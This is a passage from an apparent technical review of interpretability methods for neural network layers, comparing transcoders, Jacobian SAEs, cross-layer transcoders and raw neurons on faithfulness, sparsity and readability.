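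Dunefsky and colleagues also compared transcoder features with neurons on a task that earlier researchers had studied. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 37. They kept only the most variable units in one important feed-forward layer and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally and so didn't help with the task. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer's performance.

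### Skip transcoders

Sparse features are an inefficient way to represent a linear map. To copy a number exactly, a ReLU network needs two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, one of which is active whenever $x$ isn't zero. Copying a vector with 1,000 coordinates this way keeps about 1,000 units active on every token. If part of a feed-forward layer's computation is close to linear, an ordinary transcoder must either use features to represent that part or reproduce it inaccurately.

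Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a linear path from input to output:

$$\mathrm{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x)+W_{\text{skip}}\,x+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ starts at zero and is trained along with the other parameters. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), which adopts the design, plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs, and the linear path fixes this without lowering the features' interpretability scores.

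Features can still be traced through a skip path. If a skip path transforms an earlier feature's output $f_{\text{dec}}$, a later feature reads $f_{\text{enc}}\cdot W_{\text{skip}}f_{\text{dec}}$, which is again a fixed number. But the skip path is a dense matrix with no features of its own, so the better reconstruction comes partly from computation that the sparse features don't describe. The skip path also has no counterpart in the original layer, where everything passes through the neurons.

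### Jacobian SAEs

Another approach is to keep the original layer and look for SAE features that it connects sparsely. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on the layer's input $x$ and another on its output $y$. Each keeps its $k$ most active features. The loss adds a penalty on the connections between them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial s_j}\right|$$

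The derivatives are the connection strengths from the start of this section, with $j$ an input feature and $i$ an output feature. With 32,000 features on each side, there are about a billion derivatives per token, far too many to compute in training. But only the derivatives between active features matter, and with $k=32$ there are at most 1,024 of those per token. With this shortcut, training the pair of SAEs takes about twice as long as training a single ordinary SAE.

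On Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty made large connections much rarer. With a moderate penalty, reconstruction was only slightly worse than for ordinary SAEs, and automated interpretability scores were about the same. Connections were also sparser in trained networks than in the same networks with random weights, and the penalty helped more in the trained ones. This comparison is a useful control because the usual interpretability scores don't distinguish trained networks from random ones.

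Farnik and colleagues also tested whether the derivatives predict the effect of a large change. They lowered an input feature's activation by 1, where the median activation was 2.5. For 97.7% of the pairs, the derivative predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly. This answers the worry that small derivatives might hide large effects, at least when only one feature changes. It doesn't show that the connection has the same strength on a different token, where other neurons are active. Jacobian SAEs reduce the number of connections, but unlike a transcoder they don't give each connection a fixed strength.

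Jacobian SAEs appeal to anyone who wants units to match the computation because they keep the real layer in place, so no imitation can get its mechanism wrong. The SAEs on the layer's input and output still introduce reconstruction errors. A Jacobian SAE identifies the few input features that an output feature depends on, but it doesn't explain how the neurons produce those connections, whereas a transcoder breaks up the computation in between. Farnik and colleagues built the method for GPT-2-style layers, one layer at a time, though they expect it to extend easily to the gated layers of newer models. They don't think a meaningful numerical comparison with transcoders is possible yet.

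### Comparisons with ordinary SAEs

Easier tracing would be less useful if transcoders had worse features than SAEs, so Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two in a blind test on one layer of Pythia-410M. They mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 from an SAE trained on the layer's input, and judged each from the texts that activated it most. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, a difference well within chance. But 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the interpretable transcoder features.

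Dunefsky and colleagues also measured how much the language-modelling loss rose when a transcoder replaced a feed-forward layer, or when an SAE reconstructed the layer's output. On GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better at the same sparsity. The comparison somewhat favours transcoders, because limited computing power led the researchers to tune the learning rate on transcoders and reuse it for the SAEs.

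Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on the same model and data, and found that the transcoder features were significantly more interpretable. Their other tests, which included using features as probes for known concepts, gave mixed results.

The advantage in reconstruction nearly disappears on FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator with separate streams for text and image tokens. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) compares transcoders and SAEs on both streams at three depths, using the same architecture and training setup and changing only the objective. In all six cases, the transcoders' trade-off between error and sparsity was comparable to the SAEs' or modestly better. Matching an SAE is still a fairly good result for a transcoder, because an SAE is given the vector it has to reproduce, while a transcoder has to compute it from the layer's input.

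Transcoders, then, mainly add tracing, and Mazur and colleagues tested how much it helps. The generator often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. They suppressed a feature for red together with three other features, and compared ways of choosing the three. Over eight such prompts, choosing them from an attribution graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images. Choosing features that tend to be active along with the red one produced it in 76.7%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The graph-based choice ruined the object in 13.8% of images, against 21.7% for the other method. Both sets of features came from the same transcoders, so the test measured the value of tracing, not whether transcoder features are better than SAE features.

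### A test with known units

None of these comparisons can show whether a method finds the units the layer really uses, because nobody has a list of those units for an ordinary language model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model for which such a list exists. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Its feed-forward layers compute

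$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big)$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the others to zero. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and $K=8$. Every output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, the columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ that belong to the active neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues first checked that these neurons are readable. One, for example, fires on the moral at the end of a story. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to sort new texts by whether they activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 66.7% for one with equally wide layers. Guessing gives 50%. Small groups of neurons could also reproduce the model's predictions. For 15 of 16 prompts,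 a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the expected word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

They then trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, giving each 8,192 features with eight active, the same numbers as the layer itself. The transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.010, against 0.038 for the SAE. To see whether the methods had found the real units, they matched each neuron's output vector with the closest decoder vector and averaged the cosine similarities. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The ranking held when they changed the number of active features or the way of choosing them, with three training runs for each setting:

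| Setting | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Cosine to true output vectors, transcoder | Cosine to true output vectors, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 active features | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| 4 active features | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| 16 active features | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK (8 active on average) | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

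Although the transcoder does clearly better, it is far from recovering the neurons. A cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, and the match for the neurons' input vectors was worse, at 0.564. For comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The average counts every neuron equally, so rarely active neurons may lower it while hardly affecting the error. Still, the transcoder imitated the layer with 1% error, using the right number of units and the right sparsity, but its units on average only roughly resembled the real ones.

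The test also favours transcoders by construction, because the true units have the same form as a transcoder's units. Each reads along one direction, applies a threshold and writes along one direction. A transcoder that copied $V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$ would reproduce the layer.

Korznikov and colleagues reply that the SAE's assumption holds exactly too, because every output really is a sparse sum of dictionary vectors. They add that the transcoder had the harder task, and that it did better even in the settings where its rule for choosing active features differed from the layer's. The reply is only partly convincing. An SAE with the correct decoder could still fail, because its linear encoder has to identify which eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors were added together, given only their sum. It generally can't do this exactly, while the transcoder's encoder can copy the layer's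 own rule. The transcoder also kept the layer's general form and the correct number of units in every setting. The experiment shows that when a layer consists of sparse ReLU units, imitating the layer finds those units better than reconstructing its output does.

Ordinary layers are dense. They have far fewer neurons than a transcoder has features, and many of those neurons are active at once. It is an open question whether these layers contain sparse units of this kind. If the large advantage in the controlled test depended on the match in form, the near-tie on the image generator would make sense, although the two experiments differ in many other ways. Most current language models also use gated layers, and a ReLU feature can only approximate the product that a gated neuron computes.

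In a second experiment, closer to the dense case, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, with an error of 0.078. Each sparse neuron was associated mainly with about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron with about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time. Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons of this kind. A natural next step would be to train a transcoder on this dense layer and see whether it finds the sparse layer's 8,192 neurons. Success would show that transcoders can undo this sort of compression, but not that a dense layer trained directly on text is a compressed version of any sparse layer.

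The evidence for dense language models is so far only indirect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines 13 openly available transcoders and finds that features whose weights line up closely with a single neuron account for more than half of the activations in late layers. In those cases the transcoder has recovered one of the network's own units. The remaining features have no known counterpart in the network.

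## How faithfully transcoders reproduce the layer

A transcoder with low error may still work differently from the layer it imitates. In a small network with a known mechanism, researchers can look for such differences directly. For a real language model, they have to compare the transcoder's derivatives, features and responses to edits with those of the layer.

### A memorised input in a small network

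In the absolute-value network of Olah, the transcoder learned a special unit for the repeated input $p$, which has ones in its first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The unit adds

$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x-b)$$

to the output. The units for the first three coordinates changed as well. They rotated until none of them fired on $p$, which left the new unit to supply the output there.

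With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, the unit gives the correct values (1, 1, 1) for the first three coordinates on $p$. If the third input drops to 0.5, the real layer outputs (1, 1, 0.5), but the unit outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) as long as the other units stay off, because each transcoder output depends on all three inputs. For these coordinates, the layer's Jacobian at $p$ is the identity matrix and the unit's is a matrix of equal entries, so their cosine similarity is $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ for any $\lambda$.

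Olah got rid of this unit by penalising the difference between the two Jacobians. Computing both matrices for every input would cost far too much, but a random vector $v$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 makes it unnecessary, because

$$\mathbb{E}_v\lVert Jv-\hat Jv\rVert^2=\lVert J-\hat J\rVert_F^2$$

The training procedure therefore only has to compare how the layer and the transcoder respond to random nudges. Matching Jacobians did not fully fix the problem, because the units for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated. Olah also warns that a transcoder could improve its Jacobian match using features that contribute almost nothing to the output. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias has a large gradient even when it is barely active.

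Language models probably memorise some of their training text, in which case a good transcoder should have features for it. A transcoder feature for one memorised input could therefore mean that the model memorised the input, or that only the transcoder did.

### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey and colleagues proposed mixtures of linear transforms in response to a related problem. Transcoders had split addition into many lookup features, such as one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to get a sum that ends in 5. But other research suggests that language models place numbers on a geometric structure and add them by transforming that structure. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations that replicated and extended work on transcoder circuits, found the same problem. Training preserves the information in the activations, but the objective does not require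 preserving their geometry.

A mixture keeps more of that structure because each unit applies a whole matrix to the residual stream. The best results came from combining matrices of different ranks, with two transforms of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32 for every one of rank 512. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, even the smallest mixtures had a better trade-off between error and sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computing power. The largest of those transcoders had about 10 million features. However, the sparsity measure counts even a transform of rank 512 as only one active unit.

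Rank could explain the mixtures' higher Jacobian alignment in the 18-layer model, but the trend with size is harder to explain away. Larger transcoders had lower Jacobian alignment than smaller ones, while the mixtures' alignment was more stable across sizes. Enlarging a transcoder to reduce its error may therefore make it a less faithful imitation of the layer.

Mixtures are harder to interpret. It is usually easy to tell when a transform is active; for example, one fires on full stops and another on Spanish text. But a transform has no fixed output vector, so describing what it does requires training SAEs before and after the layer, then listing which features it turns into which. Some of the results make sense and others explain little. One "France" transform turned a "France" feature into a "Paris" feature, which explains no more than saying that the first feature led to the second. *Towards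 Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) independently proposes a similar design, with tens of thousands of specialised sublayers per layer. Its transforms have full rank and share parameters to reduce the total number.

### Cross-layer transcoders and shorter graphs

Neighbouring layers often repeat one another's work. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven through per-layer transcoders that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder can replace the chain with a feature that writes to all later layers. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of layer $\ell$'s output is

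$$\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate output vector for every layer it can write to. Training fits all layers together by minimizing the sum of their errors.

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs. In a capital-city analogy, for example, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders to 2.3. On another prompt, the replacement score rose from 0.37 to 0.61, while graph completeness hardly changed (0.78 against 0.80). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues confirmed the advantage in replacement score on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters, though they describe per-layer transcoders as not dramatically worse. They also found that adding a linear skip path to per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 reduced the reconstruction error but didn't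 improve the replacement score, perhaps because the skip path passes on errors from earlier layers.

The features leave out a good deal of the layer's computation. The largest cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base with a fixed total of 360 active features per token, which could be divided unevenly among the 36 layers. It left 27.1% of the variance unexplained. When every layer instead had ten active features per token, the unexplained variance was above 40% in layers 15 to 19.

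The unexplained part can be the part a researcher wants to understand. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the refusal features.

They also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of edits. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. A broader test compared how a perturbation spreads through the original model and through the replacement fitted to the prompt. One layer after the perturbation, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over later layers, so short chains of cause and effect in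 these graphs are more trustworthy than long ones. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on the direction of the response and much worse on its size.

### When the shorter graph skips a step

Merging a chain is harmless if the layers only repeat a signal. But in the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other. The shorter cross-layer graph does not show this interaction, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfaithful if the original model does work this way.

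*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a network with a known mechanism. Its four inputs are each −1 or +1, and it computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The weights, set by hand, do this in two steps:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

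$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features detected combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder's circuit therefore implies that erasing $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ before the second layer reads them should make no difference, but in the real network this destroys the answer.

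One can write a shortcut of this kind by hand:

$$i=\sum_{s,t\in\{-1,+1\}}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(a-b)+t(c-d)-3\big)$$

The shortcut is right on all 16 possible inputs, but it doesn't match the original network when $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$. The original network then gets $e=2$ and outputs 1, while every term of the shortcut is 0.

The usual sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors stacked together. A feature that writes vectors of length 1 to four layers has a stacked length of 2, while four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. Once an early feature is active, having it write to more layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features later. Under a TopK rule, which counts only active features, the extra outputs add no penalty.

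Evidence from real models is weaker because nobody knows the correct circuit. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, but per-layer transcoders trained the same way did not. The two types also led to different explanations of why Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" when continuing a common software licence. The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, while the cross-layer graph looked like pure recall. Steering the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", with a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. The cross-layer graph therefore seems to have left out something that affects the answer.

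The allocation of features in Qwen3-8B-Base fits this only partly. Zhuo and colleagues found that layer 3 received 13.8 active features on average, more than its low error would suggest, which they link to early features needing few resources. The last layer received 0.9. But the largest allocation, 14.4, went to layer 16, one of the hardest to imitate.

### Two input directions for each gated neuron

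Checking whether a feature in a per-layer transcoder copies a neuron requires first deciding which direction the neuron reads. A gated neuron has two candidates, its row in the gate matrix and its row in the up matrix. Shabalin and Piotrowski worked out this direction for strong activations.

Write $g=w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ and $u=w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$. When $g$ is large and positive, SiLU hardly changes it, so the neuron's value is about $gu$. A little algebra gives

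$$gu=\tfrac14\Big[\big((w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}})\cdot x\big)^2-\big((w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}})\cdot x\big)^2\Big]$$

If $g=u=3$, the first square is 36 and the second is 0, so the neuron's value is 9. If $g=3$ and $u=-3$, only the second square is nonzero, and the value is −9. So a strongly positive activation comes from the direction $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$ and a strongly negative one from $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the same directions from the gradient, which is approximately $u\,w_{\text{gate}}+g\,w_{\text{up}}$, and call them the neuron's effective encoders.

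They therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign, with opposite output vectors. The approximation works best when $g$ and $u$ are about equally large. It gives little information about weak activations, which they mostly leave aside.

### Pruned neurons against transcoders

Keeping only the few dozen strongest neurons on each token turns the original layer into a narrow transcoder. Without adjustment, this works badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, which is worse than always giving the average output. This is probably because the model rescales the layer's output afterwards. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore multiplied the pruned output by a trained matrix, which starts as the identity and can mix the coordinates of the residual stream.

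In every model family tested, the pruned neurons with this correction beat transcoders on KL but not on unexplained variance. Adding a skip path from the layer's input and an extra term for each neuron then reduced the unexplained variance but did not improve KL.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to transcoders because the correction was trained partly to lower KL, while a standard transcoder is not. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that further training on the network's final output also lowers the KL of a transcoder replacement, though it does not raise the replacement score. A fairer test would give both methods the same correction.

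### Features that match a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. A typical neuron feature also fires when its neuron is strongly active, though only about a third as often. A transcoder with enough features has neuron features for most neurons. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of neurons with a matching feature rose from 78% to 93% as the dictionary grew from 32,000 to 256,000 features.

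The share of activations that neuron features account for depends on the threshold and the layer. With a threshold of 0.6, two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, the share is 58% in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. With a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model, it ranges from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders and is above half in seven of them.

The Jacobians are a stronger reason to take neuron features seriously. At the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian has an alignment of about 0.3 with the original layer's. The neuron features alone also reach about 0.3, while all the other features together reach about 0.05. Superposition doesn't easily explain the 0.05, because a transcoder feature that captured the one strong direction Olah expects from a spread-out feature should improve the match.

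Pruned neurons did even better, by 0.1 to 0.2 in the late layers of six Gemma transcoders. This advantage is less impressive because their Jacobian consists of terms taken directly from the original Jacobian.

Training two transcoders from different random seeds gives a similar picture, at least for those that use a TopK rule:

| Features in the dictionary | Features that recur in the other run | Neuron features | Features that are both |
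|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 counting the two signs separately. Expanding the dictionary from 256,000 features to a million added hardly any recurring features. But with JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold, about 67,000 features recurred in a dictionary of 262,000, and only about 13,000 features matched a neuron. At least 80% of the recurring features therefore didn't match one. Shabalin and Piotrowski report these features without explaining them. The features weaken their broader claim that only neuron features have a stable counterpart in the layer, especially since most of the public transcoders they studied use JumpReLU.

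The training procedure also affects the features. In TopK transcoders, the encoder vectors of features that match no neuron stayed close to their random starting points, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while those of features that match a neuron ended up almost perpendicular to their starting points. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions instead, 92% of features had encoders with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% from a random start, and training reached the same loss faster. For most features, then, the objective hardly determines where the encoder points. In JumpReLU transcoders, however, most of the active features moved away from their starting points.

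A further experiment separates the effect of the training target from that of the transcoder's form. It shows that a layer can have the same form as the one it imitates and reproduce its outputs very accurately, yet still compute with different units. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new gated layer to reproduce the outputs of a layer in Gemma 3 4B with the same form and width. The new layer left 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but only 73% of the original neurons had a match above 0.7. With half as many neurons in the new layer, that share fell to 28%. With an eighth as many, it fell to 0.9%, although the unexplained variance rose only to 15%.

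### Addition in Llama

Earlier researchers traced two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In one transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the 87 features that write most strongly into the same small output space as the neurons. Subtracting these features' contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as much as removing the neurons.

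Shabalin and Piotrowski divided the 87 features into 63 that closely match the neurons and 24 that match them less well. Removing the 63 alone lowered accuracy only to 75.2%, and removing the 24 alone had no noticeable effect. They regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training, but removing both groups lowered accuracy 45 percentage points further than removing the 63 alone. Either each group can partly compensate for the loss of the other, or removing the 63 leaves the model so close to failure that a small further loss sharply reduces accuracy. The experiment confirms that the neuron-like features help to cause the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the other 24 are irrelevant.

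The study covers dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, uses mostly English text, and measures faithfulness mainly through Jacobians. Its only result for cross-layer transcoders is preliminary and comes from two models: the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it tends to resemble a neuron. In a transcoder for one mixture-of-experts layer, only about a quarter of the layer's neurons had a matching feature.

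### What transcoders add to the neurons

Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and for each pair chose the single unit that best distinguished texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of the words. They checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of pairs with transcoder features and for none with neurons.

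The result depends heavily on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the rate was 21.7% for a transcoder trained with nested dictionaries, 2.6% for a plain TopK one and 0.6% for neurons. In Gemma 4 26B, the rate was 20.1% for neurons in the routed experts, so having many more neurons may partly serve the same purpose.

On 113 other classification tasks, the best single neuron did better on average than the best single transcoder feature in all nine comparisons. There is reason to discount this result, because a good classification score doesn't show that any of the units represents the concept. For the word pairs, eight neurons together could recognise a pair almost perfectly, even though none of them was a detector for it.

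The Gemma transcoders also had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token, though TopK transcoders did not. Transcoder features are also easier to interpret outside their strongest activations. In another test, a language model was given ten excerpts for each of two units and had to match a new excerpt to one of the units. Neurons and transcoder features scored about equally well when the excerpts came from the top of each unit's activation range. Both scores fell when the excerpts came from the whole range, but the scores for neurons fell noticeably further.

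One case shows how a transcoder can make neurons easier to read. When Gemma 3 4B is asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 activate. One also fires on "transparent", another on colours in general, and the third on words that sound like "red", such as "Teddy". A TopK transcoder has features whose strongest activations are all on "red". The decoder vector of one such feature has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors, and 0.73 with the output vector of the closest single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model itself represents such features.

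## Raw neurons as units of analysis

A transcoder adds errors that the original neurons don't have, so training one makes sense only if its features give simpler or more readable explanations. Many researchers assumed they would, because circuits built from neurons seemed to need far more units than circuits built from learned features. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong coordinates and a poor method for ranking them.

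### Neurons and output coordinates

Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output as their neuron baseline. Those coordinates come after the output matrix, so they are as arbitrary as the coordinates of the residual stream. Even a concept that involves only one neuron will usually change nearly all of them.

Arora and colleagues measured the difference on Llama 3.1 8B, using the subject-verb agreement test. The test has four sentence templates, some of which put another noun between the subject and the verb. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each sentence is paired with a version whose subject is switched between singular and plural. For each template, the researchers used 300 pairs to rank the units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb form, then tested the top-ranked units as a circuit on 40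 new pairs. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of output coordinates, though still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features.

### How RelP ranks neurons

For that comparison, Arora and colleagues ranked the units with integrated gradients, a standard method. It moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on the counterpart sentence to its value on the original. At each step it computes how fast the model's preference changes with the activation, then it multiplies the average rate by the total change in activation. With ten steps, this takes ten backward passes, each computing derivatives from the output back to the neurons. The estimates can be noisy in deep models.

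RelP, which Arora and colleagues developed at the same time as another group, needs only one backward pass:

1. Run the model on the sentence as usual and store the intermediate values.
2. For the backward pass, treat part of each nonlinear operation as a constant. SiLU multiplies $z$ by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$, and RelP holds the sigmoid at its stored value. It does the same with the attention weights and with the factor that rescales the stream before each layer.
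3. Where a gated layer multiplies two numbers, halve the derivative that goes back to each of them.
4. Take the derivative of the preference $m$ with respect to each neuron's activation $v$, and multiply it by the difference in that activation between the sentence $x$ and its counterpart $x'$:

$$\text{score}(v)=\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{linear}}}{\partial v}$$

The halving prevents double counting. Suppose a gated neuron has a gate input of 2 and an up input of 3. Its activation is $2\times\mathrm{sigmoid}(2)\times3\approx5.28$. Multiplying each input by its ordinary derivative would credit the gate input with 6.54 and the up input with 5.28, for a total of more than twice the activation. With the sigmoid fixed and the derivatives halved, each input gets 2.64, and the two add up to the activation of 5.28. The total credit therefore stays the same as it passes back from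 layer to layer.

With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's almost 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. Arora and colleagues tested the circuits in the original model, so the linear approximations affected only which neurons they picked. They conclude that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features.

Neurons do form a small circuit, but it is less certain that they match SAEs. A poor ranking makes a circuit look larger than it needs to be, so each measured size is only an upper limit on the smallest possible size. Switching the ranking method to RelP removed the neurons' disadvantage. It also slightly improved the results for SAEs trained on layer outputs, but not for SAEs trained on the residual stream, which another method may suit better.

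The task is also very narrow. The score $m$ compares two forms of the same verb, so a circuit can score perfectly even if it would never predict that verb. Attention heads keep running during the test and perform part of the computation.

The connections between neurons are much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. A person could read through a list of 200 neurons, but not a graph of 100,000 connections.

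### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis with neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. From these they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. The 23 neurons fell into the same six groups as the transcoder features, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

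They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way one would expect from the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Only the "state" group did not change the top answer. On most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

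These interventions act on the unmodified model, so they are good evidence that the neurons help produce the answer. The labels deserve more caution, because Arora and colleagues already knew the six groups when they picked the 23 neurons, and another 234 remain unexplained. Some descriptions also fit their group only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds mainly to words ending in "un".

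The ranking was also less selective than in the agreement test, because it didn't use counterpart questions. A neuron that is equally active on a sentence and its counterpart scores zero in the paired version of RelP, but it can score highly in the unpaired version, which uses the whole activation instead of the difference. This matters for neurons like Yavuz's capital-city neurons, which supply a nearly constant signal. Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons from the circuits by hand.

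### Was polysemanticity misread?

A small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody understands. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata works at the AI startup Goodfire and earlier helped find some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons.

Several of those examples come from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that the network was storing "car" in this combination so that later neurons could read it out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Another well-known neuron responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V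 shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Cammarata also retrained the network with the same model size and training data, but with architectural improvements of the kind developed since the original. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. This suggests that the original neurons were hard to interpret largely because of the network's architecture, not because the layer had too few of them.

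Varying the size of the network tests superposition more directly. If a network that runs short of neurons starts to represent unrelated things with the same neurons, small versions should be harder to interpret than large ones. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The small ones had coarser concepts. For example, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, where a larger network had a separate neuron for each. This is evidence against superposition in that network, but it may not apply to language models, which have to represent far more than an image classifier does.

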